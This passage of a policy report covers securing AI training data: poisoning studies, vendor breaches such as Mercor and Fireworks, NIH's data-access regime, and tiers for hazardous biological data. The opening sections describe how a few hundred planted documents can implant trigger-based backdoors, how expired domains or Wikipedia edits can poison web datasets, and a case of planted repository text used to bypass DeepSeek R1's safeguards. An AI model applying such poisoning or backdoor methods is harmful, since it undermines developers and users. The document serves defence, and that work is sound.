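The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, about one six-hundredth of the share in earlier work.

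Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that shapes how a model responds to users. They trained two existing models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Labs often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors. An attacker might infiltrate these contractors, but researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web data.

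The study has important limits. Its largest model was small by the standards of current frontier models, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that labs do before release. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. Banerjee and Aarne write that the result suggests a few documents could poison a model of any size, a claim that goes beyond what the experiments tested. They also cite a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and later used that text to get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account he co-wrote.

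A lab can't rely on people reading samples of web data to find poisoned documents. If documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 155 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and would have to read about 430,000 for an even chance. Sampling works far better on a purchased set of 100,000 examples. If 250 are poisoned, reading 1,000 gives a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one, though the reader still has to recognise it.

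Web data can also change between being listed in a dataset and being downloaded. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy expired web addresses that a public dataset still listed and put new content there, or edit Wikipedia just before the scheduled snapshot that many developers use. To defend against the first attack, the paper recommended recording a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content.

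### One dataset from purchase to deletion

Suppose a lab wants to train an agent for office work and buys two million customer-support messages from a software company that has closed. The practices in the table are a proposal, and the job titles would differ between labs.

| Step | Practice | Owner | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The contract sets out origin, consent, permitted uses and whether the seller may sell to others | Data purchasing lead | Signed licence and list of sources |
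| Intake check | Staff scan the files in an isolated store for malware, personal details and planted text | Data security engineer | Hash of each file, scan results and name of the person who released it |
| Labelling | Contractors see only their assigned messages, inside the lab's own tool | Vendor manager | Who labelled each message, and when |
| Storage | The lab keeps a read-only master and gives each cleaned version a number | Data platform team | Version history and access log |
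| Use in training | Training jobs accept only registered versions | Head of the training run | List of the versions that went into each checkpoint |
| Deletion | The lab and its vendors delete every copy, including temporary ones | The dataset's owner | Confirmation from each holder, and a list of models trained on the data |

The intake check can't fix a bad purchase. In 2026 the bankrupt Spirit Airlines offered for sale 80,000 email accounts, 500 million internal messages and more than 20 million files. Google seemed to have won with a $10 million bid until the data company Micro1 offered $2.5 million more. According to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), the sale is on hold after the flight attendants' union objected that it included members' private information. The union doesn't oppose the sale itself but wants identifying details removed.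 Google said it would not receive personal information, but a lawyer for a privacy group doubted that anonymising the data would solve everything. Messages mention medical appointments and family problems in free text, which is much harder to clean than a column of names.

A lab can check contractors' labelling cheaply by having a second person relabel a random 2 per cent of the messages. A contractor who tampers with 250 messages then has a 99 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked. The second labeller should work for a different vendor if possible, so that one corrupt manager can't assign both labellers.

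The record for each training run is probably the most useful of the six. If a supplier admits a year later that someone tampered with its files, the lab can look up which checkpoints were trained on them. A hash won't reveal tampering that happened before the lab received the data, because it shows only whether a file has changed since the hash was computed.

Deleting training data is less complete than deleting a stray checkpoint, because a model trained on the data keeps what it learned after the files are gone. Reliably removing what it learned may require retraining the model without the deleted data. American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete the model too. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

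### How NIH shares genetic data

Geneticists have worked under signed data agreements since 2007. NIH keeps genetic data from human volunteers in dbGaP, a controlled-access database, mostly under a policy it issued in August 2014 (NIH, 2014). A researcher who wants the data must name the dataset and explain the project. An NIH data access committee then decides whether the project fits what the volunteers agreed to. The researcher and their institution must also accept a Data Use Certification. Breaking its terms is a compliance violation, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. NIH can respond by suspending or ending access.

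On 25 January 2025, NIH began requiring users with new or renewed agreements to meet NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for protecting sensitive government information on computers outside the government. The University of Maryland, Baltimore says this applies whether or not NIH funds the researcher, and that anyone who uses an outside cloud company must attest that the company's system complies. According to the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, the update also set minimum standards for developers who oversee the repositories. COGR (2024), an association of research institutions, says developers must take security training that NIH specifies, report a violation within 24 hours of learning of it, and follow up within three business days. In September, NIH (2025) set security and operating standards for the repositories themselves.

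The regime has worked well when NIH had to recall data. In one case, a dataset included someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH knew who had downloaded the dataset, so it could ask all 49 users to destroy their copies and the resulting analyses. NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) records that the agency did so and confirmed that the users had complied.

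That summary lists 38 violations from 2007 to July 2018, which is few for a database that many institutions use. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NIH learned of later violations from researchers' progress updates, researchers' own reports and whistleblowers. These violations included compromised servers, access by unapproved people and for-profit research that the terms prohibited. NIH had no procedures for monitoring compliance comprehensively, so the low count may mostly reflect how little it checked. The attestations have the same weakness as the self-assessments that the Pentagon once accepted from contractors. In a December notice in the Federal Register (2025), NIH said that the newer security standards and the rules for developers strengthen its controlled-access practices.

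AI labs can copy NIH's use of named users, stated purposes and short reporting deadlines. NIH's bargaining position is harder to copy. NIH holds data that geneticists can't get elsewhere, so it can set terms before releasing it. A lab can do the same when it sends a vendor its own material, such as grading instructions or answers from an unreleased model. When a lab buys a dataset, the vendor already has the data, so the lab can't withhold it until the vendor accepts its terms.

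### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data for AI companies, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In late March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free program many companies use to connect to AI services. These versions stole passwords and access keys. They were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor confirmed that it was among the thousands of companies affected.

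The extent of the theft is less certain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that court filings and the hackers put it at about four terabytes, including source code, video interviews and identity documents. The breach may have exposed the personal details of more than 40,000 people. The labs were also worried about their selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies, which Mercor may have held for several competitors at once. Mercor's spokesperson would not comment on whether customers' data had been accessed, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

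Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects, and Anthropic made no public comment at the time. Meta had still not resumed in July, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). By then Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year had risen 70 per cent to $614 million. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reported that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice the figure of a year earlier. Mercor may have improved its security since the breach, but its customers' demand for data outweighed any general loss of trust.

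OpenAI had been stricter with a less important supplier. In November 2025 an intruder took names, email addresses and rough locations of some OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised* reports that OpenAI also planned stricter security requirements for all outside partners. A company can replace an analytics tool much faster than it can rebuild a network of specialists who already know its grading instructions.

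### Fireworks AI, broken into twice

Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for other companies, reported two breaches in October 2026. In the first, intruders used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts, and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). In the second, they got in through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The Russian edition of Inc. reports that Fireworks later listed model weights and datasets among the compromised information. This shows that data and customised models can be taken by the same route, though frontier weights were probably not stolen, since the company specialises in open models.

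Some of the people harmed had never dealt with Fireworks. Uber notified nearly 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal data. An attacker also obtained a key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks, and used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that Notion, which makes office software, disconnected its systems on 3 November, deleted its data at Fireworks and ended the relationship. By then the intruders had transcripts of some customers' chats, though regular deletion would have left them less to take.

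### When the supplier sells to a rival

A lab can lose the benefit of its data without a break-in, because the vendor may legally sell the same product to someone else. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese labs. Some of it is reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and software grades the results. A Chinese lab that buys an environment already in use at OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have to find out for itself which products work.

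American labs may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, but the vendor's staff still remember what went wrong the first time and can build a similar environment faster for the next customer. A contract can restrict the use of the files much more effectively than the use of that experience.

Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor's sales to China. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Competitors have an obvious interest in the accusation, and China brought in only about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, according to a Forbes report that ChinaTalk cites. That share may grow, because The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans an Asian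 office and more clients in the region, including Chinese model developers.

### What contracts can do

A lab can't give a vendor's annotators a written warning or dismiss them, and they may never take the lab's security course. The lab can extend its security rules to these workers mainly through its contract with the vendor, which can require the vendor to train them, limit what each one sees and act against those who break the rules.

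The most useful clauses would probably copy NIH's 24-hour reporting deadline, let the lab test the vendor's systems, and require deletion as soon as a project ends. They should also bind the vendor's suppliers, since Mercor was attacked through free software and Fireworks through a cloud company. To enforce deletion, the lab could withhold part of the payment until the vendor shows that it has deleted the files.

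Labs have the bargaining power to insist on security terms in vendor contracts if they act together. About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. But a single lab that demands costly security may lose the best experts to a less demanding rival. The labs' industry forum could publish standard security clauses so that each lab doesn't have to negotiate its own. None of the labs appears to have published its vendor contracts, so outsiders can't tell how many already contain such terms.

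Tools for securing weights also work fairly well for training data, especially expiring access and training software that rejects unregistered files. Incidents seem to do less to drive security for data than for weights, as Mercor's growth suggests. Legal pressure is stronger for data in one respect, because a company that loses personal data in Europe must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach. No similar duty covers grading instructions or simulated tasks that contain no personal data.

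### Tiers for hazardous biological data

Some biological data is dangerous because of what a model could learn from it. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed five "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*. Most biological data would stay open, but controls would tighten for data from which a model could learn how genetic changes make a virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity. The levels resemble those that biologists adopted in the 1970s for containing recombinant DNA, but they apply to information instead of organisms.

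Two studies from 2025 help show what such restrictions could achieve. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 300 million tokens of later training meant to restore the knowledge, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. James Black and colleagues had a less reassuring result with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data. Further training on 110 viruses that infect people restored some of the missing ability.

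The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison. But Black's team could use public viral sequences, which suggests that leaving data out of a model protects less when anyone can download the data and add it back. Tiers should therefore work best for new experimental results that nobody has posted online.

Restrictions also slow vaccine research and other useful work, particularly for scientists whose institutions can't afford secure computers. Data access committees like NIH's could handle requests for data at the top levels if they decided quickly, but GAO's findings suggest they would also need to check what users do after approval. An AI lab could adopt the levels for its own data without waiting for a government. It would have to include the questions and answers it commissions from biologists, since these may be as hazardous as anything in a public database.

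### Openness about training data

Authors want to know whether a lab used their work, and scientists want to examine the data behind a model's errors. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers often call a model open while withholding the training data that others would need to reproduce it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A California law in force since January 2026 requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems. xAI challenged that law in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

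The companies' objection is reasonable for some details. A full list of websites would help an attacker choose where to plant documents, and a list of vendors would help a thief choose which companies to break into. The proportions in which a lab mixes its sources are also valuable know-how. A summary by type of source reveals much less, and authors could search for their own works through a query service without seeing the whole list.

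Auditors need the complete record and a way to know that the lab hasn't rewritten it after a complaint. A lab could publish a hash of each training run's data list on the day the run starts. The hash would reveal almost nothing about the sources. If a court or regulator later asked for the list, the lab could hand it over in confidence, and anyone with the file could recompute the hash and check whether it matched the published one.
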